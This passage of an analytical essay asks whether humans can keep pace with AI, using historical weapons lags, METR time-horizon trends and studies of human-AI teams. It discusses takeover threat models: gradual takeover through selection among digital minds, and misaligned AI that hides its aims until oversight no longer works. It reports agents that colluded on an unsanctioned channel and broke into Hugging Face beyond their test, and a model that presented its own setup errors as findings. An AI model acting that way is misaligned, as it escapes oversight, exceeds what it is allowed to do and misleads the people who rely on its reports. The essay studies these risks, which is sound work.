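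Some of what makes an AI system capable is also knowledge, such as a method of proof or a way to find faults in software, and people may be able to learn that. The rest comes from its substrate, the physical machinery it runs on, which gives it abilities that people cannot gain through study. A computer can run faster than a brain. An operator can copy a trained model exactly, let the copies share one memory, and have them work on thousands of parts of a job at once.

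In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes a future in which AI systems think 100 times as fast as people. Such a system would do a year of human thinking in less than four days. The figure comes from a scenario, and nobody has measured it. But even a much smaller ratio would be a problem for human learners, because a student who works harder still thinks at human speed.

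An empire had to train each new gunner, whereas the owner of a trained AI model can copy it. Software agents with shared memory can also use a discovery as soon as one of them saves it, while human experts first have to hear about a colleague's discovery, read it and understand it.

A mathematical project from August 2026 shows these advantages working together. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had formalized a complete proof. On August 7, agents running Anthropic's model Claude began formalizing one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. They took about eleven days, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the output at 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of nearly two theorems a minute. Someone who read a line every second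 for eight hours a day would need about fifteen months to read the result.

The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. It keeps every mathematical statement in a single tree and tracks which statements depend on others. Agents can therefore prove different branches at the same time and build on one another's finished work. People can use Prove2Me too, but dozens of people could not read one another's work nearly as fast as the agents can.

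For comparison with the human pace, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project in 2024 to formalize the theorem by hand, and even then he planned to assume results already known in the 1980s. According to TNW, when an email told him that the whole proof had been formalized, he assumed the sender was a crank.

In a second, smaller case, which TNW also reports, three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem, which dates from 1937, shows that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The researchers' subscriptions gave them the use of Claude's speed without making them any faster themselves. So the substrate argument shows that people cannot match AI unaided, but it does not rule out that they could keep up by using it.

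Both cases also suit the argument unusually well. A formal proof splits into thousands of pieces that a computer can check immediately. TNW points out that the Fermat project verified known mathematics rather than discovering anything new, and calls verification the easier half. Much of what decides who holds power happens more slowly. Running more copies of a model does not make concrete set faster or get a nervous ally to commit sooner, so a 100 to 1 advantage in thinking would usually mean a smaller advantage in getting things done.

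### Losing to AI gradually

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could lose to AI even if it lacked the speed and ruthlessness of Kokotajlo's conquerors. In the October 2025 essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon makes several optimistic assumptions. AI improves smoothly, and researchers can run many informative experiments on systems near human level. The first systems far above that level are somewhat kind to people, and defensive technology stops any one of them from suddenly racing ahead. But Raemon also assumes that nobody fully solves AI alignment and that no single authority governs all the resulting AI systems.

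Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, some ten to eighty years later because of natural selection among digital minds. These minds are easy to copy and change, so there would soon be many varieties. Some would try to acquire as much as they could, and Raemon thinks one such line would be enough. The greedy and the restrained could both grow while the solar system still had unclaimed resources. Once those ran out, the greedy ones would have more, and so would their descendants.

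A small difference in growth can produce this result. Suppose restrained AI systems increase their resources by 5 percent a year and greedy ones by 10 percent, and the greedy ones start with 1 percent of the total. The greedy systems would have about 9 percent of the total after fifty years and slightly more than half after a hundred. Raemon expects events to move hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, in which case those hundred years of growth would take a year or less.

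Raemon illustrates the pressure on well-meaning powers with the computer game *Factorio*, in which a stranded player builds factories on a planet with native creatures. Raemon tried to leave the natives alone, but the only visible oil fields were in the middle of one of their colonies, and natives living near an iron mine kept attacking. Raemon eventually found oil elsewhere, which took a lot of time, but destroying the settlement near the mine seemed more and more reasonable. Raemon acknowledges that a game is weak evidence and adds real cases, such as the seizure of Native American land as the United States spread west. Raemon uses these examples to argue that a power with ordinary human morals can still be terrible for weaker neighbors.

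In this future, people who wanted to keep up would have to turn themselves into something more powerful, perhaps by moving their minds onto computers. This would be a kind of catch-up, since they would gain the advantages of running on computers, but Raemon counts being forced to leave one's humanity behind among the bad outcomes. Raemon accepts that AI systems that still care about people would solve the problem if they agreed on permanent protections while they were still the dominant group. People would then depend mainly on friendly AI systems to resist while resistance was still possible.

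The argument has many parts, and Raemon admits to being very uncertain about it. One commenter on the essay notes that if defenders could hold a region of space against any attacker, the losers of the race would miss out on the rest of the universe but would not go extinct. Another thinks the argument is needlessly complicated, because humans in control of very powerful AI might treat everyone else as colonizers treated the colonized, even without any evolution among machines.

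### Objections that deny the gap

Some critics doubt that the gap would become so large. *Limits to Learning* argues that individual brains do not explain human intelligence, and that studying slices of Einstein's brain would not reveal why he was so smart. If intelligence depends mostly on what a society has accumulated, a faster or larger artificial brain would not be enough to put an AI far ahead of humanity. It would also have to learn by experimenting in the world, which takes time.

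This is a serious point about a single isolated machine, but it is less convincing about current AI systems, which learn from much of what people have written and can pass results to one another. The agents in the Fermat project, for example, were themselves building up a shared stock of knowledge.

A related objection is that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo treats this as the most plausible remaining barrier to progress. He thinks it matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. It could matter more in diplomacy or war, where examples are few and mistakes have serious consequences.

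### Objections that deny only the danger

Other critics accept that AI may become far more capable than people but deny that people would therefore lose control. Their simplest argument is that AI systems start out inside human institutions. Unlike Cortés, who arrived with his own men and weapons, an AI system runs on chips owned by a company, in a building that a government can inspect. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare to one another.

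Kokotajlo's team built a proposal on this view. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China verify each other's data centers, hold back the most dangerous research and delay superintelligence until 2040, while other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Unlike the Incas, who had no way to delay Spain, people who still control the hardware can delay AI, so they could stop the gap from growing without learning anything that AI knows.

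He is not optimistic about such a deal, which his team gives a 5 to 20 percent chance. Even with one, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. His main worry is that a misaligned AI could recognize its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to, in which case an off switch would help only if its owner detected the misalignment in time.

Other critics expect AI systems to bargain with people. They argue that if AI improves gradually, there will be a long period in which trade would be a better option for AI systems than a risky takeover. AI systems could get very rich by selling their work, and would want stable property laws to protect their wealth from one another. Those laws would also protect people who owned shares or drew pensions, much as they protect retired people now.

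The reply is that retired people can vote and have younger relatives who expect to grow old. Colonial rulers needed local workers and taxpayers, but much more capable AI might be able to produce anything people could offer at lower cost. AI systems might also obey the law only until they could safely break it. Bargaining seems plausible while people still have something to trade, but that doesn't show the bargain would last.

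Division among AI systems might not protect humans. Different companies build the systems, and their aims may conflict, but the conquistadors were divided too. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war while they were still subduing Peru. Division can even hasten an attack. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes rival groups of AI systems that would each grow stronger by waiting, but would risk losing the most accessible resources to whichever group moved first. A group with human allies might move early.

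Some evidence already suggests that AI agents can cooperate when nobody intends them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These were one company's agents in one test, so the episode provides little evidence about whether rival companies' systems would unite against people.

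The most basic objection is that AI is not an opponent. Critics argue that empires wanted land and labor, while an AI system needs neither, has no aims of its own and does nothing until someone prompts it. They prefer to compare AI to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a danger people created by using a powerful tool carelessly.

This described chatbots better than it describes agents, which can work on a task for hours and choose their own steps. Nobody told the agents in OpenAI's test to break into Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. An aim supplied by someone else can still lead an AI system to treat people as obstacles. The objection weakens the comparison with Cortés, who had planned a conquest. It hardly affects Raemon's argument, because selection favors whatever spreads, with or without a plan.

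## The view that people can keep pace by using AI

Peoples who faced riflemen could match them only by getting rifles, and they did. The third view is that people can likewise keep pace with AI by using it. The researchers who formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days were no faster than other mathematicians on their own, but they had Claude. On this view, the gap that matters is between AI-assisted humans and an AI system acting alone, not between the best AI system and an unaided person. If every improvement in AI also improves what its users can do, users can keep up, and rapid progress is no longer a reason for despair.

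The size of that gap depends on how far the AI that people can use and trust falls short of the AI they are up against, and on how much people improve or worsen their AI's work. If both sides have the same model, people keep pace when they make no difference to its decisions, pull ahead when they improve them, and fall behind when they delay or overrule good ones.

The output of a team of people and AI doesn't show how much the people contribute or whether they can tell when the AI is wrong. Better models will almost certainly raise the team's output over time, but they may also shrink the people's share of it and make the AI's mistakes harder to spot. A company whose staff approve everything its AI proposes could be very productive while nobody there is really in control.

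### Using AI for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out one version of this view in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025). The name d/acc is short for "defensive acceleration", though Buterin also uses the d to mean "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He worries that superintelligent AI, built in the wrong way, could bring doom or a permanent loss of human power. He proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as secure software and protection against epidemics, over those that help them do harm.

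The 2023 essay compares such technology to mountains, which helped the Swiss and the hill peoples of Southeast Asia stay free of stronger states. Catch-up then requires less, because a people in the mountains doesn't have to equal the army below, only to make conquest not worth the losses. If defense is easier than attack, people with somewhat weaker AI could hold out. Whether it is easier is far from certain, and the answer probably differs from one field to another. A software company can fix a flaw once for all its customers, but a new virus can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

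Buterin also prefers AI that strengthens a person's own thinking to AI that works alone. He argues that people who take part in each step have less reason to hand the planning over to a machine. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, called Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours. Entrepreneur First, the startup incubator Clifford co-founded, then opened a program inspired by it.

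The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, is more concerned with the speed of AI progress. AI already helps to build better AI, and if that process accelerates, safety work that relies on human labor alone will probably fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to use a large share of their most advanced AI to help make each new level of capability safe, judge how risky a system is, and hold back development when necessary. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but cannot yet overpower people who take precautions. The colonial equivalent would be a period in which the weaker side can still resist and can recruit help from the stronger side.

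One reader complained in a comment on *AI for AI safety* that the essay maps people's worries well but not the real-world problems. The criticism is fair. Carlsmith offers a framework that explains what would have to go right, but experiments are needed to find out whether AI can do this work and whether people can tell if it has.

Speed is a problem for Buterin's plan in particular. If a person has to read and approve every step, the team can only work at human speed, however fast its AI is. To keep pace with an AI system acting alone, the team has to let its own AI decide more and more. Rival companies and armies will be tempted to do the same, because checking less lets them move faster. Past some point, the person no longer makes the decisions, and the plan has failed to keep people in charge even if the team is winning.

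### What people add in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Martech Zone gives the difference as a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g measures differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, an average combined result would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Martech Zone also wrongly says that combinations did worse than "either working alone". They did much better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64, but where the AI was the better partner, they tended to do worse than the AI alone.

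Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. When people made the final decision with the AI's advice, they were right 69 percent of the time, so they overruled too many of its correct answers. But in an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on the AI. According to MIT Sloan, combinations also looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions.

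These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. The average therefore probably overstates how well teams of people and AI would now do on similar tasks, because the AI would outperform the person more often. But most of the experiments had people choose between a few answers, which is different from working with an agent for a day.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the gloomy conclusion. It argues that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI, and that human–AI combinations did better in experiments where participants saw the right answer after each decision. This is encouraging for work with quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, but less so for diplomacy or war, where the right answer may take years to emerge.

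Researchers have had trouble measuring how much AI helps programmers as the tools change. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that experienced developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The researchers began a larger experiment that August, but this time many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. The researchers think their new figures understate AI's benefit, because the developers who declined are probably the ones who gain most from it.

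A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), got around this problem by giving everybody AI. It randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This directly supports the claim that better AI makes its users more capable, although the evidence comes from a single task. The whole gain could have come from the better model, so the result doesn't show what the people contributed.

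### Mixed chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing on the same side. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried a new form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 about a month earlier without computers. Kasparov's gift for calculation gave him little advantage because Topalov could use a computer to calculate.

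In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to people, computers or teams of both. Grandmasters with strong computers entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary ones. They were skilled at choosing which positions to have the computers examine and at comparing the results. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with a computer could beat a strong computer alone or a strong player who worked badly with one. People who expect humans to keep pace with AI have cited this result ever since.

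The human advantage came from the programs' weaknesses. Chess programs misjudged some long-term plans and blocked positions, and a person could notice when two programs disagreed and look further. As the programs improved, people had less to correct. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match in 2006 to Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy. Mixed teams still won more games than unassisted programs, 53 to 42, at a freestyle event in 2014, though such totals depend on how many of each took part.

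Few tournaments compared the same engine with and without a human partner, so it is hard to say exactly when people stopped adding strength. By the late 2010s, there was little sign that a person could make the best engines play better at normal speeds. Some experts maintain that players still contribute in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use computers. But almost all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so whatever players add seldom changes the result.

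A mixed team could therefore beat a computer for at least eight years after the best human had lost to one, and perhaps for seventeen or more. People remained useful during that time because their strengths differed from the computer's, but that difference did not last. The chess players also had an advantage that users of a misaligned AI would lack, since no engine ever played to make its own side lose.

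### Work that AI still gets wrong

General AI has not yet reached the point that chess engines have. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do the work of Epoch's employees. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

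*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style for a graphic, but it put so much information in the graphic that it was hard to read.

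Among the newer models Hong reported on in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Both still fell short, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks the models recycled existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points between versions released ten weeks apart.

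The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and an AI agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent, so most of the projects still need a professional.

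AI research also still seems to need people. After testing an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but was unsure.

In late 2026, people still contribute, mostly by choosing what to work on and by judging and fixing the AI's output. Their share is shrinking one task at a time. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

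Defenders of the third view can reply that some of what people contribute isn't skill. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, so once the engine found better moves, the person had nothing left to decide. Governing a country is different, because people have to choose what they want before anyone can pursue it. A minister with no technical ability can still set the aims of a large department. This is probably the best reason to expect a lasting role for people, but it requires that the minister can find out whether the department did what it was told.

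### Knowing when the AI is wrong

People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them, even in their own trade. In the early-2025 study that Becker and colleagues recall, experienced programmers working on projects they knew well predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had actually made the work take about 20 percent longer.

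In the test at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra made an error that a hurried reader could miss. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognized the setup mistake because they knew how such experiments work. A client without that background might have published the finding.

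Errors of this kind may become typical. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, though it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. They are presumably also harder to watch for, since nobody can give a new user a short list of what to check.

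People who could have done the work themselves are best able to catch such mistakes. If fewer people learn to do the work because the AI usually does it well, fewer will be able to tell when it has made a mistake. Another AI system could check the work, but people would then have to know whether to trust that system.

### A gun without the foundry

None of this helps people who have no capable AI to use. Open-weight models provide the most durable access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with suitable computers can run the model without permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far these models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the companies that control them. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had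 reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

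Even a three-month lag matters because AI improves a lot in that time. At Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months, a follower 93 days behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a follower 177 days behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

The lag may also be longer where it matters most. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months, but Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. They also report that in Epoch's test, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that suited closed models. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than his figures suggest.

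Running a large model takes computing hardware as well as the weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, while planning to publish the weights so that other organizations could run the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). AI capability therefore spreads within months to companies and governments that have data centers, while everyone else has to rent it or use smaller models.

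Someone who holds a copy of such a model is like a person who owns a gun but not the foundry that made it. Unlike the gun owner, they can duplicate what they have for almost nothing, but they cannot make the next model without a huge number of chips and people who know how to train a model on them. Meanwhile, the developer that has both keeps releasing better models.

Users of AI also acquire less of the skill themselves. A Ngāpuhi warrior who had learned to shoot could use any other musket. People who lose access to their AI keep only what they happened to learn while using it, because the capability stays in the AI.

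Unlike a musket, an AI could also have aims of its own. If the most capable AI turned out to be misaligned, the best tools on the market might be copies of the system people were trying to resist, or closely related to it. People would then have to use older or weaker models that they had reason to trust. The relevant lag would be between the best AI and the best AI that people can trust, which Raschka's figures don't measure.

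## How fast the leader improved and how fast followers learned

In 1700, an army that received its new muskets three months late lost almost nothing, because the new muskets were much like the old ones. With AI, three months is enough for a follower to fall well behind. How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader improves, and a short formula describes the relationship.

Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g per year, and the follower reaches each level L years after the leader. The leader's advantage, meaning its capability divided by the follower's, is then e^(gL). If the frontier doubles every D years, the same advantage is 2^(L/D).

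Neither formula includes the date, so the gap shrinks only if L or g falls. If the leader speeds up while the lag stays the same, the gap widens.

If the leader improves at rate g and a follower who starts L years behind improves at a faster rate f, the follower catches up in gL/(f − g) years. For example, if the leader improves by 1.5 percent a year, a follower who starts 30 years behind and improves by 6 percent a year catches up in ten years.

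### Guns before 1800

The 1.5 percent figure comes from Hoffman (2011), *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, which estimated how fast European firearms improved between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. The estimate relies on buyers' records of what they paid, because nobody at the time measured gunsmiths' skill.

His method starts from the fact that most guns came from many small workshops in competition with one another, which kept the price of a gun close to the cost of making it. If that price fell relative to what the maker paid for labor, metal, wood and capital, the maker must have been getting more guns out of the same inputs. Economists call this total factor productivity growth. Hoffman estimated it with the equation

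ln(p/w₀) − Σ sᵢ ln(wᵢ/w₀) = a − bt + u

Here p is the price of the weapon, w₀ is a skilled worker's wage, the wᵢ are the prices of the other inputs and the sᵢ are their shares of the cost. The year is t, a is a constant and u is the error. The left side is the weapon's price compared with the cost of its inputs. Fitting a straight line to it over time gives b, the yearly rate of productivity growth. Hoffman had to guess the cost shares, but other reasonable guesses changed the results by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

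English artillery makers improved by 1.4 percent a year between 1382 and 1439. The rate was 0.8 percent for English pistols and 0.6 percent for English muskets and French artillery. For French muskets it was 0.1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Hoffman instead compared weapons with similar civilian goods, such as spades and nails, he got rates from 0.3 to 2.4 percent. The fastest improvement he found was 3 percent a year, for the crude early handguns that Frankfurt bought between 1399 and 1431. Metalworkers there were learning to cast them with less copper, which was risky because early guns often blew up.

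These rates were remarkable for their time, though they look tiny today. Productivity in most of the preindustrial economy usually grew by no more than 0.1 percent a year. Hoffman thinks his figures are too low if anything, because prices miss most improvements in quality.

He also calculated a closer measure of fighting power, successful shots per minute for each French infantryman. Around 1600, a matchlock musket fired about once a minute and misfired half the time, and only about 40 percent of the infantry had guns, while the rest carried pikes. Each man therefore averaged 0.2 successful shots per minute. By 1750, every infantryman had a flintlock that fired three times a minute and misfired a third of the time, which raised the average to 2. This tenfold increase over 150 years works out to about 1.5 percent a year, and most of it came from simple inventions such as the bayonet, the ramrod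 and the paper cartridge. Growth was faster in the last fifty years, at about 2.2 percent a year.

If firepower improves by 1.5 percent a year, a 30-year lag gives the leader an advantage of e^0.45, or about 1.6. An army that far behind could match the leader's firepower by bringing 60 percent more infantry.

Slow growth can still open a large gap if it lasts long enough. China invented gunpowder weapons, and Japanese soldiers discovered how to keep up continuous musket fire about twenty years before Europeans did. By the late seventeenth century, China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had all fallen behind western Europe. Asian rulers tried to shorten the lag by hiring Europeans. By one claim, some 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were in India in 1565. Chinese emperors got help with cannon designs from Jesuit missionaries, who knew the designs only from books, and Chinese craftsmen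 cast the cannons.

A ruler who hired an expert got the current weapon design but not the ability to develop the next one. Hoffman argues that Europeans kept improving their weapons because they fought one another almost constantly and learned from it. A ruler who fought fewer wars with guns had to keep buying the improvements. Hoffman also cautions that better weapons alone don't explain the European conquests, since taxation, organization, disease and divisions among Europe's opponents also contributed.

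### The rifle revolution

In the nineteenth century g rose sharply. The British army adopted percussion muskets around 1840, a muzzle-loading rifle in 1853, a breech-loader in 1866, a better one in 1871 and a magazine rifle in 1888. It began buying Maxim machine guns at about the same time as the magazine rifle. A trained soldier could fire about three rounds a minute with the 1853 rifle and perhaps twenty with the 1888 rifle. Rate of fire therefore grew about 5.4 percent a year, more than three times the earlier French rate, and this figure excludes large gains in range and accuracy. At 5.4 percent, a 30-year lag gives the leader an advantage of about 5 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 at the French rate.

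Each time a European army changed rifles, dealers bought the old ones and shipped many to Africa, so African buyers mostly received the generation that Europeans had just discarded. Samori's army moved to breech-loaders and repeating rifles in 1891–92, about 25 years after Britain and France had adopted breech-loaders. The delay came mainly from which guns were available to buy. Learning accounted for little of it, since a man who could shoot a musket needed only weeks to handle a newer gun.

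In Sudan, a follower that did not keep improving its weapons fell behind. In 1883 the forces of the Mahdi, a religious leader, destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 and captured its Remington rifles. Fifteen years later, at Omdurman, their successors still relied on those rifles, along with spears and swords, but faced magazine rifles, modern artillery and Maxim guns. More than 10,000 of them died, compared with 48 on the British and Egyptian side.

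Ethiopia avoided this partly because its opponent also brought old weapons. Most Italian soldiers at Adwa in 1896 carried a rifle designed in 1870, although Italy had adopted a better one in 1891. Empires often kept their best equipment at home, so a follower's weapons could be much closer to those it faced in battle than to the best available. Followers in AI benefit less from this kind of delay, because a developer can switch every copy of a system to the newest model at once.

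### Learning fast and still losing

The Aztecs faced an enemy whose weapons hardly improved during the war. The Spanish had much the same swords, crossbows and cannon in 1521 as they had brought in 1519, and their main new weapon was thirteen small warships they built for the lake around Tenochtitlan.

The Aztecs adapted to nearly everything the Spanish used against them. They stopped charging straight at cannon and dodged from side to side. They fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses, and drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the ships. They also made captured crossbowmen show them how to shoot. They adapted in about two years, much faster than most of the followers who bought guns.

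The Aztecs learned quickly but still lost, to smallpox, to Spain's native allies and to a siege that cut off their city's food and fresh water. The lag formula leaves out these factors. It gives the size of the gap, but a follower also has to close that gap while it can still resist. A people facing AI would likewise have to learn quickly and catch up while they could still resist.

### How fast AI is improving

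The best available estimate of g for AI comes from time horizons. To calculate one, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

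In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. It rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reported later in 2026 falls between METR's figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

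Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing in January that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, though METR had changed its test tasks by then.

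The horizon estimates are rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the January set, people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. METR expanded the tasks again in November, and Kinniment and colleagues say in that update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The rate of growth is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, which is all the lag model needs, always changed by less than 10 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

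Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, also shows fast progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Mantell and Stewart describe as higher than the earlier trend predicted. The index measures progress in points rather than multiples, so it can't be used for g in the formula, but it can be used to estimate L. At 14 points a year, a model 14 points behind the best one is about a year behind.

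### How long people need

In 1993 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues published a study of violin students at a Berlin music academy. The best students had practiced for an average of more than 10,000 hours by the age of twenty. Later research found wide variation around this average, which had become famous as a rule. In a 2007 study of chess players by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, one player reached master level after about 3,000 hours and another needed more than 23,000.

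Other critics doubt that practice matters as much as Ericsson thought. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues combined 88 studies and found that practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences in performance at games, but less than 1 percent in the professions. These results suggest that effort alone may not make someone an expert, but they don't make training any shorter. Even 3,000 hours is a year and a half of full-time work.

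Training is also getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found that American inventors' age at first invention was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. In a study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that they began to produce major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. He argues that this is because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. For human learners, then, L tends to rise as the frontier advances, but catch-up requires it to fall.

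Jones also found that inventors coped by specializing and working in larger teams. A society can therefore keep advancing even though each member takes longer to train, and its lag need not equal one person's training time.

The table puts the historical and the AI figures into the same formula.

| Leader's frontier | Growth | Lag | Doublings during the lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
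| French infantry fire, 1600–1750 | 1.5% a year | 30 years | 0.65 | 1.6 times |
| British rifle fire, 1853–1888 | about 5.4% a year | 30 years | 2.3 | about 5 times |
| AI time horizon, trend since 2019 | doubles every 7 months | 10 years | 17 | about 145,000 times |
| AI time horizon, latest trend | doubles every 3.6 months | 10 years | 33 | about 10 billion times |
| AI time horizon, latest trend | doubles every 3.6 months | 1.5 years | 5 | 32 times |

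The ten years represent a long professional training, and the year and a half is the time the fastest chess player took. The professionals who attempt METR's tasks fall between the two, averaging about five years of relevant experience, which is about 17 doublings at the latest rate.

These calculations show how much AI progress would have to slow before an ordinary training period stopped being a problem. For ten years of training to set a follower back no more than a 30-year lag did in the age of the rifle, the doubling time would have to rise from 3.6 months to more than four years. The larger numbers are not forecasts. A horizon 10 billion times as long as a working week would mean a task that takes one person 200 million years, and nobody could test a system on it.

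### What the units can and cannot support

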